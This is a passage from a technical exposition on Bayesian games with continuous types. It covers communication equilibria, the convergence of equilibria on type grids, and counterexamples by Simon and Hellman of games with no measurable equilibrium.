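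Players may be willing to obey a mediator's recommendations but still have a reason to lie about their types, as one of Carbonell-Nicolau's examples shows. Two players choose between A and B, and each independently has type 0 or 1 with equal probability. Types do not affect payoffs. Player 1 earns 2 if the choices match and 1 if they differ, and player 2 always earns 1. A mediator tosses a coin between A and B and recommends the result to player 2. The mediator recommends the same action to player 1 if he reports type 0, but always recommends A if he reports type 1. When player 1 has type 1 and reports it, he learns nothing about the coin from his recommendation, so he gains nothing by disobeying. But he can report type 0 instead, learn the result, and raise his expected payoff from 1.5 to 2. The rule is therefore a correlated equilibrium under Stinchcombe's definition, which considers only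 disobedience, but it is not a communication equilibrium, which also requires honest reporting.

Carbonell-Nicolau's theorem covers games with compact metric type and action spaces and with bounded payoffs that are measurable and continuous in actions. It places no condition on the prior, so players may observe the same number. Every such game has a countable list of behavioural strategies with the following property. Suppose the players are restricted to larger and larger finite sets of strategies that together include the whole list, and each restricted game has an equilibrium. If these equilibria converge, their limit is a communication equilibrium of the original game. Each strategy is defined for every type in the interval, so the restricted games are not quite grids of types.

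The list consists of continuous strategies, chosen so that every continuous strategy has a listed one as close to it as we like. If a player could profit in the limit by lying or disobeying, some strategy on the list would come close to that deviation. That strategy would already have been available and profitable in one of the finite games, contradicting the assumption that the players were in equilibrium there.

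Convergence in this theorem requires that the joint distribution of types and actions converge, and also the distribution that would result if one player misreported his type by any fixed rule. Suppose that player 1 has only one action, while player 2 chooses between A and B. A gives each player 1, and B gives 2 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. The players have the same type, either 0 or 1. The only communication equilibrium is for player 2 always to choose A. Suppose instead that a mediator recommends A when the reports agree and B when they differ. If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same, so the two rules would be equivalent under a definition of convergence that ignored misreports. But the second rule is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would lie to get 2 instead of 1.

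Carbonell-Nicolau also uses a version of the alternating example to show that one cannot strengthen the conclusion to Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that the finite games' equilibria converge, and he leaves open whether every game in this class has a communication equilibrium.

### Extra equilibria on a grid

A grid can cause trouble even when types are independent and the continuum game has only one equilibrium. The investment game with k = 0.6 and b = 0.4 has the single cutoff 1/3 when types are uniform on [0,1]. Suppose instead that the two players' types are drawn independently from ten equally likely values, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.

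If the opponent invests when his type is at least 0.3, he invests with probability 0.8, and a player of type t expects t − 0.6 + 0.32 = t − 0.28 from investing. Type 0.3 gains 0.02 and type 0.2 would lose 0.08, so the best reply is to invest from 0.3 up. If the opponent invests only from 0.4 up, he invests with probability 0.7, and a player of type t expects t − 0.32. Type 0.4 gains 0.08 and type 0.3 would lose 0.02, so the best reply is to invest from 0.4 up. Each of these strategies is therefore an equilibrium when both players use it. In a third equilibrium, types from 0.4 up invest and type 0.3 invests with probability 1/2. The opponent then invests with probability 0.75, so a player of type t expects t − 0.3 and type 0.3 is indifferent.

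This happens because type 0.3 has probability 0.1, so whether the opponent invests at that type changes the expected bonus by 0.04 and moves the best-reply threshold between 0.28 and 0.32. Type 0.3 lies between these values, so a player of that type wants to invest if the opponent's type 0.3 invests and to stay out if it does not.

Now let the types be 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. If the opponent invests from j/n up, he invests with probability (n − j + 1)/n, and the best-reply threshold is 0.2 + 0.4(j − 1)/n. Investing from j/n up is an equilibrium if this threshold lies between (j − 1)/n and j/n, which means that

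n/3 − 2/3 ≤ j ≤ n/3 + 1.

For every n of at least 3, exactly two whole numbers satisfy this, namely n/3 rounded down and the next number up. A grid of 100 types therefore has equilibria with cutoffs 0.33 and 0.34, and a grid of 1,000 types has equilibria with cutoffs 0.333 and 0.334. Both cutoffs lie within 1/n of 1/3, and the two strategies differ only in the action of one type, which has probability 1/n. The two equilibria converge as the grid becomes finer, but no finite grid has just one, so we cannot find the number of equilibria in the continuum game by counting those on a fine grid.

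Drawing the types without replacement removes the extra equilibria. *Constrained School Choice with Incomplete Information* draws its students' types this way, so that a type's strategy does not affect its own incentives. If the two investors draw from the ten types without replacement, each type knows that his opponent is one of the other nine. We can then find the equilibrium by eliminating bad choices. Types from 0.7 up always invest, since they profit even alone. Type 0.6 then faces an opponent who invests with probability at least 4/9, so he invests too. The same reasoning applies in turn to types 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, with type 0.3 expecting a payoff of at least 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.4 × 7/9, which is about 0.011. Type 0.1 never invests, since he would lose 0.1 even if the opponent were certain to invest. Type 0.2 then expects at most 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.4 × 8/9, which is about −0.044, so he stays out.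 The only equilibrium is therefore for types from 0.3 up to invest.

### Limits when information has a density

Milgrom and Weber's paper on distributional strategies has a second theorem, on how equilibria vary with the game, that relies on the continuity of expected payoffs. Continuity is also enough for grids, by a short argument. Suppose that information is absolutely continuous, so that expected payoffs are jointly continuous under weak convergence. In the nth grid game, each player learns only which cell of the nth grid contains his type. Let σ₁ⁿ and σ₂ⁿ be equilibrium strategies for this game. By compactness, some subsequence of these pairs converges weakly to a pair σ₁, σ₂.

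Take any strategy τ to which player 1 might deviate in the continuum game. For each grid, let τⁿ give every type in a cell the average of the action probabilities that τ prescribes in that cell. Player 1 could have used τⁿ on the nth grid, so

U₁(τⁿ, σ₂ⁿ) ≤ U₁(σ₁ⁿ, σ₂ⁿ).

As the cells shrink, τⁿ converges to τ. By joint continuity, the inequality also holds in the limit, so U₁(τ, σ₂) ≤ U₁(σ₁, σ₂). The same holds for player 2, so the limit is an equilibrium. In the coordination game, the right-hand side is 6 for every grid but 3 at the limit, so joint continuity fails and the argument does not apply.

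A little private noise rules out endless alternation in that game. Suppose player 1 sees t, while player 2 sees t plus an independent error, uniform between −0.01 and 0.01. The two observations now have a joint density. If the players alternate on strips of width 0.001, player 1 believes player 2's observation is equally likely to be anywhere in a window 20 strips wide. Except near the ends of the interval, player 2 chooses L on ten of these strips. L therefore has an expected payoff of 5 and R has an expected payoff of 1, so the types assigned R would rather choose L.

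### Monotone strategies and Helly's theorem

Restricting attention to strategies in which higher types take weakly higher actions also prevents endless alternation. With two actions, such a strategy switches at most once, whereas the alternating strategy on 2ⁿ intervals switches 2ⁿ − 1 times.

By Helly's selection theorem, every sequence of nondecreasing functions s₁, s₂, … from [0,1] to [0,1] has a subsequence that converges to a nondecreasing function s at every point where s is continuous.

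1. List the rational numbers in [0,1]. The values of the functions at the first rational are numbers between 0 and 1, so some subsequence of them converges. From that subsequence, choose a further one that also converges at the second rational, and continue in this way. The sequence made up of the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on converges at every rational.
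2. Define s(t) as the least upper bound of the limits at rationals up to t. This function is nondecreasing, because the limits at the rationals are.
3. Suppose that s is continuous at t. For any ε > 0, choose rationals p and q on either side of t such that s(q) − s(p) < ε. Each function in the sequence is nondecreasing, so its value at t lies between its values at p and q. These converge to limits less than about ε apart, so the value at t must eventually come within about ε of s(t).

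The third step requires monotonicity, because if a function can go up and down between p and q, its values at those points do not restrict its value at t.

A nondecreasing function has at most countably many jumps, since the jumps skip non-overlapping ranges of values and each range contains a different rational number. If types are atomless, the types where jumps occur have probability zero, so the strategies converge for almost every type. Both players' actions then converge for almost every pair (t₁, t₂), which weak convergence would not guarantee. If payoffs are also bounded and continuous in actions, expected payoffs converge.

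The argument does not depend on how the types are correlated, because the exceptional pairs are those in which t₁ or t₂ falls on a jump, and each of these events has probability zero under that player's own distribution. Limits of monotone grid equilibria are therefore equilibria even when both players see the same number. In the coordination game, if L is the lower action, "L up to c and R above c" is an equilibrium for every c between 0 and 1, so if the cutoffs cₙ converge to c, the limiting strategies are an equilibrium with cutoff c. Stinchcombe notes that Reny's existence theorem for monotone strategies does not need Milgrom and Weber's condition on information. Athey uses Helly's theorem in the same way for finer and finer grids of actions.

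### Convergence results for type grids

#### Finite actions

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Convergence of Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Infinite Bayesian Games under Discretization*, apply Helly's theorem to strategies that need not be monotone. For each action x, they define F(t) as the integral, over types from 0 to t, of the probability of choosing x. F is nondecreasing for any strategy because probabilities are never negative. Helly's theorem then gives a single subsequence along which F converges for every action.

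The drawback is that F records a strategy only in cumulative form. For the alternating strategies, the cumulative function for L converges to t/2, which is also the cumulative function for playing L with probability 1/2 at every type. Convergence of F amounts to weak convergence, so the theorem needs further assumptions. Huang and Zhu consider two players with finitely many actions each. Types lie in [0,1] and have a continuous joint density with positive marginals, and payoffs are continuous in both types. The joint density rules out the case where both players observe the same random variable.

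For each n they use the types 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, treat all n² pairs of types as equally likely, and multiply the payoffs by the density, as in Milgrom and Weber's proof. They show that a subsequence of the grid equilibria converges to a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which also proves that one exists. If the limit were not an equilibrium, some player would have a profitable deviation that involves no randomisation. By continuity in types, they can copy this deviation onto a sufficiently fine grid, where it would still be profitable.

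When the continuum game has a single equilibrium, the whole sequence of grid equilibria converges to it, whichever equilibrium one picks on each grid. This is because every subsequence has a further subsequence that converges to an equilibrium of the continuum game, and there is only one. This explains why the two cutoffs in the investment game had to merge.

Huang and Zhu say that the theorem extends directly to types with several dimensions, because a one-to-one map from a square onto an interval exists. But such a map cannot be continuous, so payoffs that vary continuously with a two-dimensional type may jump once the type becomes a single number. The proof relies on payoffs being continuous in the type.

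They also stress that convergence guarantees nothing about any particular grid, and cite earlier counterexamples in which a finite approximation is misleading. Their algorithm therefore solves the game on successive grids and tests each solution in the continuum game. It stops when no player could gain more than a chosen ε by deviating in that game, or when it reaches a maximum grid size.

To apply the test to the ten-type investment game, let each grid type stand for all the types in the tenth of the interval below it. "Invest from 0.3 up" then becomes the cutoff 0.2 in the continuum game. The best reply to an opponent with this cutoff is 0.28, and a player who uses 0.2 instead loses 0.08²/2 = 0.0032 on average. "Invest from 0.4 up" becomes the cutoff 0.3. The best reply to it is 0.32, and the loss from using 0.3 is only 0.0002. With ε = 0.01, the algorithm would accept either solution.

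#### School choice

*Constrained School Choice with Incomplete Information* proves a convergence theorem for types in [0,1]ᵈ, for any dimension d. Students submit short lists of schools, and each school ranks its applicants by a score that depends on their types. The paper uses a growing sample of k independent draws from the true distribution μ instead of an even grid. By a theorem of Varadarajan, the distribution of the sample converges weakly to μ with probability one.

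The paper warns that it matters which kind of convergence is used. A sample of k types gives probability zero to all other types, so what a behavioural strategy prescribes for them doesn't affect whether it is an equilibrium on the sample. One could therefore take any strategy p and, for each sample, obtain an equilibrium by changing p only at the sampled types. These strategies would agree with p at almost every type under μ, and so would converge to p, even if p is far from an equilibrium. The theorem instead requires the joint distributions of types and actions to converge.

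Milgrom and Weber's result on varying games does not apply directly, because a student's payoff can jump when her score overtakes another student's. *Constrained School Choice with Incomplete Information* shows that expected payoffs are still continuous if three conditions hold:

- The distribution μ is atomless.
- The scores and the students' values for the schools are continuous functions of the type, except on a set of types with probability zero.
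- Each particular score at each school has probability zero.

Under these conditions, ties and the type profiles at which payoffs jump both have probability zero in the limit. If symmetric equilibria for the samples converge, the limit is a symmetric equilibrium for μ. Likewise, if symmetric ε-equilibria converge, the limit is a symmetric ε-equilibrium for μ, with the same ε. By compactness, some subsequence always converges.

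The limiting strategy may involve randomising, even though the paper's algorithms find an equilibrium without randomisation for each sample. Neighbouring types in a sample may choose different lists, and a finer sample need not make the pattern smoother. The paper therefore estimates the limiting strategy at a type t by averaging the choices of the √k sampled types closest to t.

#### Contests

In a contest, players choose how much effort to exert, and the prizes go to those who exert the most. Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, study contests in which each player's cost of effort is a private type, drawn independently from the same distribution. With finitely many types, a symmetric equilibrium, in which all players use the same strategy, must involve randomising. If a type chose one effort with positive probability, ties would occur at that effort, and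 a player of that type could win them by working very slightly harder. Baranski and Goel show that there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium. Each type randomises over an interval of efforts, the intervals meet only at their ends, and types with lower costs have higher intervals.

With a continuum of types, by contrast, players do not randomise in the symmetric equilibrium, and effort falls as cost rises. Baranski and Goel prove that if a sequence of distributions with finitely many types converges to a continuous distribution, the distribution of equilibrium effort converges to that of the continuum equilibrium at every level of effort. They assume that the players' costs are multiples of a common function and that the continuous distribution of types is differentiable.

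For example, suppose that two players compete for a prize worth 1 and that effort x costs θx. With ten equally likely values of θ, namely 1.1, 1.2, …, 2, type θ randomises over an interval of length 0.1/θ. Type 1.5 randomises between about 0.280 and 0.346, and no type makes an effort above about 0.669. If θ is instead uniform between 1 and 2, type θ chooses the effort ln(2/θ), which is about 0.288 for type 1.5 and at most ln 2 (about 0.693). With a thousand types, every interval is shorter than 0.001, so each type's effort is almost fixed.

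Payoffs in a contest jump when one player overtakes another, so the continuity argument does not apply to this model. Baranski and Goel instead use explicit formulas for both equilibria, which their assumptions about types and costs make possible.

#### Error bounds with concave payoffs

None of these theorems gives a rate of convergence. *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2018) obtains error bounds under the stronger assumptions that action sets are convex and best replies are equi-Lipschitz, meaning that a single constant C limits how fast any best reply can change with the type. Strong concavity of the payoff in a player's own action is one sufficient condition for equi-Lipschitz best replies. The action at any type within distance δ of a grid point then differs from the action at that grid point by at most Cδ. The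 paper approximates each equilibrium strategy by a polynomial in the type and replaces the distribution of types with a carefully chosen finite one.

### Equilibria that no grid finds

The convergence theorems for general games show that limits of grid equilibria are equilibria of the continuum game (upper hemicontinuity). They do not show that every equilibrium of the continuum game is a limit of grid equilibria, a form of lower hemicontinuity that often fails. This problem does not arise when the equilibrium is unique, because the grid equilibria have nothing else to converge to.

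For example, in the investment game with k = 1, b = 1 and a continuum of types, a player of type t expects t − 1 + (1 − x) = t − x from investing if the opponent's cutoff is x. The best reply is the same cutoff x, so every cutoff between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. Suppose instead that the players draw from ten types without replacement, and that both invest from 0.6 up. Type 0.5 knows that five of the nine types his opponent might have will invest, so he expects 0.5 − 1 + 5/9, about 0.056, and invests too. Type 0.4 then expects 0.4 − 1 + 6/9, about 0.067, and also invests. The same argument applies to each lower type, down to 0.1.

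The same thing happens with any number of types and any interior cutoff. The only symmetric equilibria are for every type to invest or for no type to invest, although in the second case the highest type is indifferent and may invest with some probability. As the grid becomes finer, these equilibria converge to the cutoffs 0 and 1. Both limits are equilibria of the continuum game, but no sequence of grid equilibria converges to the cutoff 1/2.

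Monderer and Samet (1996), in *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information*, show that a tiny change in what one player knows can eliminate an equilibrium even if we allow players to make small mistakes. In their example, the state is an integer, and neighbouring integers are about equally likely. Each player chooses "Even", "Odd" or "Cooperate". Even pays 6 if the state is even and 0 otherwise, Odd pays 6 if the state is odd and 0 otherwise, and Cooperate pays 4 if both players choose it and 0 otherwise. Player 1 learns which of the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3}, … contains the state, and player 2 learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains it, with similar pairs among the negative integers. Each player thus regards odd and even as about equally likely, so choosing Even or Odd pays only about 3 on average. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players always to cooperate,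 which pays each of them 4.

Suppose that player 1 now also learns the exact state in the very unlikely event that it is 100 or 101. At 100 he chooses "Even" and earns 6. If player 2 learns that the state is 99 or 100, he believes that player 1 will fail to cooperate with probability about 1/2. Cooperating then earns player 2 at most about 2, so he does not cooperate. Player 1 therefore does not cooperate when the state is 98 or 99, and the same argument applies step by step to every other state, so the only equilibrium has no cooperation. Even if players accept any action whose expected payoff, given their information, is within 0.1 of the best available, the probability of cooperation is at most 0.04 in every state. This bound holds however far from zero the states that player 1 can identify are.

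The conclusion depends on when we measure the mistakes. If players only need to be nearly optimal on average, before they learn anything, then strategies close to universal cooperation survive, because the few types who could gain much by deviating are very unlikely. Monderer and Samet show that preserving equilibria in the stricter sense requires each player's information to stay close to what it was and, with high probability, the players to strongly believe that everyone's information is close, strongly believe that the others believe this, and so on.

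## Can a game with a continuum of types have no equilibrium at all?

A game with a continuum of types can have no equilibrium, even with a few players, two actions each, bounded payoffs and a common prior. The first example appeared in Simon's *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria* (2003) and has three players. Hellman's *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014) gives a two-player example without even approximate equilibria. In both games, each type believes that only two or three states of the world are possible. These beliefs link the states into infinite networks. The game has an equilibrium on each network taken separately, but no measurable strategies combine these equilibria into one for the whole game.

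### Why an equilibrium has to be measurable

A type who considers only two states possible calculates his interim payoff by averaging two numbers, which he can do even if the other players' strategies are not measurable. We can therefore check whether every type plays a best reply without requiring strategies to be measurable. Simon proves that equilibria in this weaker sense exist. Each network contains only countably many states, so he lists them, applies Nash's theorem to the first n, and takes a limit as n grows.

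One must then choose an equilibrium for each of uncountably many networks. No measurable rule can make these choices in Simon's game, so the proof uses the axiom of choice, under which a selection exists even when nobody can describe it. Simon remarks that whether an equilibrium exists is therefore partly a philosophical question, since someone who rejects the axiom can deny that these equilibria exist.

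Hellman excludes non-measurable strategies in his 2012 draft because nobody can construct them explicitly and their ex ante payoffs are undefined. The 2014 version also turns the example into another game, which has no equilibrium even in non-measurable strategies.

### Alternating around a circle

A rule can be easy to follow on every network and still have no measurable solution. For example, suppose types are spread uniformly around a circle of circumference 1, and each type must choose the opposite action to the type a distance c further round, where c is irrational. On any single chain t, t + c, t + 2c, …, the types alternate between L and R.

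Let A be the set of types that choose L. Rotating A by c gives exactly the types that choose R, so if A is measurable, it has probability 1/2. Rotating A by 2c gives A again. But a measurable set that an irrational rotation leaves unchanged must have probability 0 or 1, so A cannot be measurable.

This does not yet give a game without an equilibrium, because players can randomise. If the rule comes from matching pennies, every type can toss a fair coin, which leaves everyone indifferent. A counterexample must also rule out equilibria in which players randomise.

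### Simon's three-player game

The state in Simon's game is a sequence of fair coin tosses, …, x₋₁, x₀, x₁, …, that is infinite in both directions, with each toss giving a or b. Player 1 cannot distinguish the sequence from its mirror image about position 0. Players 2 and 3 cannot distinguish it from its mirror image about the point halfway between positions 0 and 1. Each player considers the two possibilities equally likely. One reflection followed by the other shifts the sequence by one place, so a network consists of a sequence, all its shifts and all their mirror images.

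Each player chooses L or R. Players 2 and 3 each want to match player 1, who wants to differ from them. Player 2 earns 1 extra if all three choose L, and player 3 earns 1 extra if all three choose R. Player 1 earns 1 if he differs from both other players and loses 1 if he matches both. If player 2 chooses L and player 3 chooses R, player 1 earns 1 for choosing L when x₀ is a, or R when x₀ is b, and 0 otherwise. If player 2 chooses R and player 3 chooses L, player 1 earns 0.

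In equilibrium, player 2 cannot give positive probability to R while player 3 gives positive probability to L. The extra payoff makes L strictly better for player 2 if player 1 is at least as likely to choose L as R, and makes R strictly better for player 3 if player 1 is at least as likely to choose R as L. A single number z therefore describes the joint behaviour of players 2 and 3. It is large and positive when both are almost certain to choose L, large and negative when both are almost certain to choose R, and 0 when player 2 chooses L and player 3 chooses R.

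For player 1 to randomise, he must be indifferent. When x₀ is a, he has an extra reason to choose L, so the other two must lean towards L to offset it. Simon scales z so that its values at the two sequences player 1 considers possible must add up to 1 if x₀ is a and to −1 if x₀ is b. Moving one place along the chain turns z into 1 − z or −1 − z, depending on a coin toss. Over two places, z rises by 2 with probability 1/4, falls by 2 with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays the same, so it follows a random walk.

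If z is a measurable function of the state, this is impossible. Shifting the sequence does not change any probabilities, so z has the same distribution at every point along the chain. If z lies between −10 and 10 with probability 0.9, then its values at any two points on the chain differ by at most 20 with probability at least 0.8. But after 10,000 double steps, the standard deviation of the change in z is about 141, so z changes by at most 20 with probability only about 0.12. The same argument works for any other bound. Simon reaches the contradiction through Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, which equates long-run averages along a chain with averages over all states.

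On the remaining chains, the players do not randomise in this way. Except for patterns that occur at most twice on a chain, and so have probability zero, either player 1 or players 2 and 3 together must alternate between L and R. The argument about the circle rules this out.

### Hellman's two-player game

Hellman reports, citing Simon, that Simon's game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, in which no type can gain more than ε by changing his action. Hellman's own game is simpler in structure and has no ε-equilibrium when ε is small enough. He adapted it from a game by Yehuda Levy in which each generation acts once and cares about what the next generation does. The version below uses the state space of the 2014 paper, as Hellman and Levy describe it, and the payoffs of the 2012 draft.

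A fair coin determines which of the two players is active, and the other player always earns 0. A second fair coin is tossed infinitely many times, and each toss gives +1 or −1. The active player sees the whole sequence, and the other sees all of it except the first toss. Neither learns who is active. A player who sees y₁, y₂, … therefore believes with probability 1/2 that he is active, with probability 1/4 that the other player is active and has seen +1, y₁, y₂, …, and with probability 1/4 that the other player is active and has seen −1, y₁, y₂, ….

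Each player chooses U or D, and the active player's payoff depends on the first toss he sees:

| First toss | Active player's action | Other plays U | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | U | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | D | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −1 | U | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −1 | D | 1 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that the other player chooses U. After +1, U is better if q is above 0.3. After −1, D is better if q is above 0.7. So if the other player's action is certain, the active player should copy it after +1 and do the opposite after −1.

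#### Why randomising does not help

A type randomises only if he is indifferent, which requires q = 0.3 after +1 or q = 0.7 after −1, so the type he faces must also randomise. The types +1, y₂, y₃, … and −1, y₂, y₃, … both face the type who sees y₂, y₃, …, and they can't both be indifferent to the same q. Hence at most one of the two types who face each randomising type can randomise. The probability that player 1 randomises is therefore at most half the probability that player 2 does, and vice versa, so both are zero.

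Almost every type therefore plays U or D for certain. If we write +1 for U and −1 for D, a type's action is y₁ times the action of the type who sees y₂, y₃, …, which is y₂ times the action of the type who sees y₃, y₄, …, and so on. Each type would have to act on whether an infinite sequence contains an odd or an even number of −1s, which in general has no answer.

The toss y₁ is fair and independent of the rest of the series, so each player plays U with probability 1/2. This remains true if we fix the first k tosses a player sees, because the next toss is fair. But if the set of types who play U were measurable, we could predict a type's action almost perfectly from its first k tosses for large k. The game therefore has no measurable equilibrium.

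#### Approximate equilibria

Now suppose each type only needs to be within 0.01 of his best expected payoff. He is active half the time, so he may lose up to 0.02 when active. Call a type decided if he plays one action with probability at least 0.9.

If a type faces a decided type, q is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, so one action is better than the other by at least 0.2. He can choose the worse action with probability at most 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, so he is also decided. If he faces an undecided type, q is at least 0.2 away from at least one of 0.3 and 0.7, so at least one of the two types who face that q is decided. By the same halving argument, undecided types have probability zero. The more likely action of almost every type therefore follows the exact rule, which gives the same contradiction. Hellman notes that the example still works after small changes to the payoffs and beliefs.

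The 2012 draft gives each of the three states a player considers possible a probability of 1/3. These beliefs cannot come from a common prior on the state space above, because each player would always believe that the other is active with probability 2/3, so the prior would have to make each of them active with probability 2/3. The draft instead numbers the stages 1, 2, 3, …. Beliefs of 1/3 would follow if stage n had probability 1/2ⁿ, but the draft specifies no such distribution. The difference does not affect incentives, because a player's action matters only when he is active, and lowering the probability that he is active from 1/2 to 1/3 changes only the size of the stakes.

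### Nearly optimal for every type, or only on average

The argument above requires almost every type to get close to his best payoff. A weaker condition is that no player can gain more than ε on average, before he learns his type. The choice between them matters here, as it does in Monderer and Samet's example. Simon calls the first concept Bayesian equilibrium and the second Harsanyi equilibrium.

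Hellman's game has approximate equilibria of the weaker kind for every ε > 0. For example, suppose each type finds the first run of ten +1s in his series and counts the −1s before it, then plays U if the number is even and D if it is odd. Such a run occurs with probability one, so the strategy is measurable. All types follow the copying rule exactly, except for some of those whose series starts with ten +1s. Types with this start have total probability 1/1,024, and each loses at most 0.3 when active, so a player can gain less than 0.00015 on average by deviating. Some of these types still lose 0.15 in expectation, so this is not an approximate equilibrium for every type. *A Bayesian Game without ϵ-equilibria* (Simon and Tomkowicz, 2018) compares such sets of types to a firewall, since they absorb the difficulties that measurability causes.

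If we lengthen the required run, the average loss tends to zero. As in the coordination game, the strategies converge weakly to fair coin tosses. These are not an equilibrium, because every type would then strictly prefer U.

Hellman and Levy (2021), in *Equilibria existence in Bayesian games*, show that this construction is an instance of a general result. Suppose that each type's beliefs cover countably many states, and that the relation of belonging to the same network is hyperfinite, meaning that a single measurable one-to-one map, applied repeatedly forwards and backwards, runs through all the states in each network. Then the game has an approximate equilibrium on average for every ε > 0. If each type considers only finitely many states possible, there are also strategies that are exactly optimal except on a set of states with probability below ε.

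#### A game without either kind

Simon and Tomkowicz constructed a three-player game that lacks even the weaker kind of approximate equilibrium for every ε up to 1/1,000. The game replaces the series of tosses with an infinite tree of them, with two branches at each node. The main player sees the whole tree. The other two players act as messengers, and each is rewarded for matching the main player's action on one of the two subtrees below the root. One messenger gets 300 for matching one action and 100 for matching the other, and the second messenger has the reverse payoffs, so the main player cannot make both indifferent at once.

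If we write actions and tosses as 0 or 1, the payoffs lead the main player to choose the sum, modulo 2, of the root toss and his actions on the two subtrees. In any approximate equilibrium with ε = 1/1,000, he randomises appreciably with probability below 0.0016, and this parity rule fails with probability at most 0.004. The proof then shows that no measurable strategy can follow the rule this closely.

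The firewall does not work here because each action depends on two others, which depend on four others, and so on. As a rough guide, suppose that a share η of types ignored the rule, independently of one another. The probability that every branch below a given type eventually reaches one of these types would be η/(1 − η), which is about 0.004 when η is 0.004. For almost all of the remaining types, the action would still depend on infinitely many tosses.

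The bound on ε is small relative to the game's largest payoffs, which reach 2,000, so the theorem does not exclude approximate equilibria in which players lose, say, a thousandth of the largest payoff. Unlike in Hellman's game, each messenger's beliefs spread half their weight over uncountably many states. Hellman and Levy conjecture, but do not prove, that the weaker kind of equilibrium can also fail to exist when beliefs cover countably many states, provided that the networks are more complex than hyperfinite ones.

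Levy (2020), in *On games without approximate equilibria*, concludes that ordinary games without types may have no approximate equilibria, even if payoffs are bounded and vary continuously with each player's strategy when the others' strategies are fixed. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception. Simon (2018), in *Locally finite knowledge structures*, cites a theorem by Mertens, Sorin and Zamir that these games have a value and optimal measurable strategies, given compactness and this kind of continuity.

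Some economists hope to avoid these failures by allowing strategies that are measurable only under a finitely additive measure, for which the probabilities of infinitely many disjoint events need not sum to the probability of their union. In *A measure theoretic paradox from a continuous colouring rule*, Simon and Tomkowicz (2022) construct an optimisation rule that people can satisfy at almost every point, but only with functions that are not measurable even in this weaker sense, if the measure must be consistent with the links between states.

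### When each type considers countably many states possible

Hellman and Levy (2017) identify which networks cause the problem. They consider games with finitely many players and actions and bounded measurable payoffs, in which each type's beliefs cover finitely or countably many states. Two states are in the same component if a chain of players' uncertainties links them, as in the networks above. The common knowledge relation, which relates states in the same component, is smooth if some measurable function takes the same value at two states exactly when they are in the same component. Equivalently, some measurable set contains exactly one state from each component.

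For example, suppose that the state is a real number. One player learns its size but not its sign, and the other learns only its fractional part. The component containing x then consists of all numbers of the form x + n or −x + n, where n is an integer. The interval [0, 1/2] contains exactly one number from each component, so the relation is smooth.

The chains around the circle are not smooth, because no measurable set contains exactly one type from each chain. The rotations of such a set by 0, ±c, ±2c, … would be disjoint, have equal probability and together cover the circle, but infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

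**Theorem (Hellman and Levy).** If the common knowledge relation is smooth, the game has a measurable equilibrium. Conversely, if finitely many players with finitely supported beliefs can generate a given non-smooth relation, then some game with that common knowledge relation has no measurable equilibrium.

The first part works by stitching together the equilibria on separate components:

1. Smoothness makes it possible to number the states in every component in a measurable way, so that each component becomes a game on the same countable list of states.
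2. Every game on this list has an equilibrium, and its set of equilibria is compact. A standard selection theorem then gives a measurable rule that picks one equilibrium for each game.
3. Each type plays the action that the rule prescribes for the game on his component.

Without smoothness, the first step fails because there is no measurable way to decide where the numbering should start.

For the converse, Hellman and Levy use a theorem from set theory to embed Hellman's game in any non-smooth relation of this kind. Any additional players always receive 0 and are there only to generate the required links. The resulting game has a common prior but no equilibrium, even an approximate one, that holds for every type. Some games on non-smooth relations do have equilibria. If payoffs are constant, for example, every measurable strategy profile is an equilibrium.

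Smoothness also determines whether a common prior over all states gives a common prior on each component. In one of their examples, player 1 sees the horizontal coordinate of a point on four line segments and player 2 sees the vertical coordinate. Each player's observation leaves two possible points, which the player thinks equally likely. The components are infinite chains in which neighbouring states must be equally likely, so no probability distribution on a single chain is consistent with the players' beliefs.

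### How much this matters in applications

Hellman and Levy regard non-smooth models as "rare and unusual cases, requiring a conscious effort to conjure up", and expect most applications to satisfy their conditions. They base this on what typical models look like, not on a survey of the applied literature. In their favour, the relation is smooth whenever the states in each component are at least some fixed distance apart, which may vary by component. But a non-smooth relation is easy to construct. In the example with a real number, adding a third player who learns the number only up to multiplication or division by an integer links each number to every number that differs from it by a fraction. In his draft, Hellman treats the examples as a warning to modellers, who often replace a large finite set of types with a continuum because it is easier to analyse.

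The theorem also leaves out most economic models with continuous types, because each type in them considers a whole interval of rival types possible, so its beliefs cover uncountably many states. If the types also have a joint density, Milgrom and Weber's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. But if some firms observe the same continuous price while the rest of their information is spread over an interval, neither theorem necessarily applies. The claim that failures are rare is therefore best supported for models in which each player's information contains independent noise.

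Requiring types to be numbers in an interval does not guarantee an equilibrium. Hellman's game can be put in this form by replacing +1 with 0 and −1 with 1, and reading the series as the binary digits of a number t. Then t is uniform on [0,1], the active player sees t, and the other player sees the fractional part of 2t. Both players' types are uniform on [0,1], and the active player's payoffs depend only on whether t is below 1/2. More generally, there is a measurable one-to-one correspondence between the interval and any uncountable standard Borel type space, so every counterexample with such types can be rewritten with types in an interval.

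As in the coordination game, a small independent error in what each player sees would give the types a joint density, and an equilibrium would then exist. The error helps by spreading each type's beliefs over many states. A weaker kind of continuity is not enough. In Simon's game, beliefs already vary continuously with the state, since sequences that agree on a long central stretch lead to beliefs about sequences that also agree on a long stretch. But two nearby types may still consider entirely different states possible, whereas with a continuous density they would assign similar probabilities to every event.

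A game without a joint density can also have an equilibrium in monotone strategies if the best replies to monotone strategies are themselves monotone, but Hellman's game fails this condition. If one player chooses U when his number is above 0.5, the other player's best reply is to choose U when her number is between 0.25 and 0.75, which is not a monotone strategy.

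## What does lattice structure offer in place of concavity?

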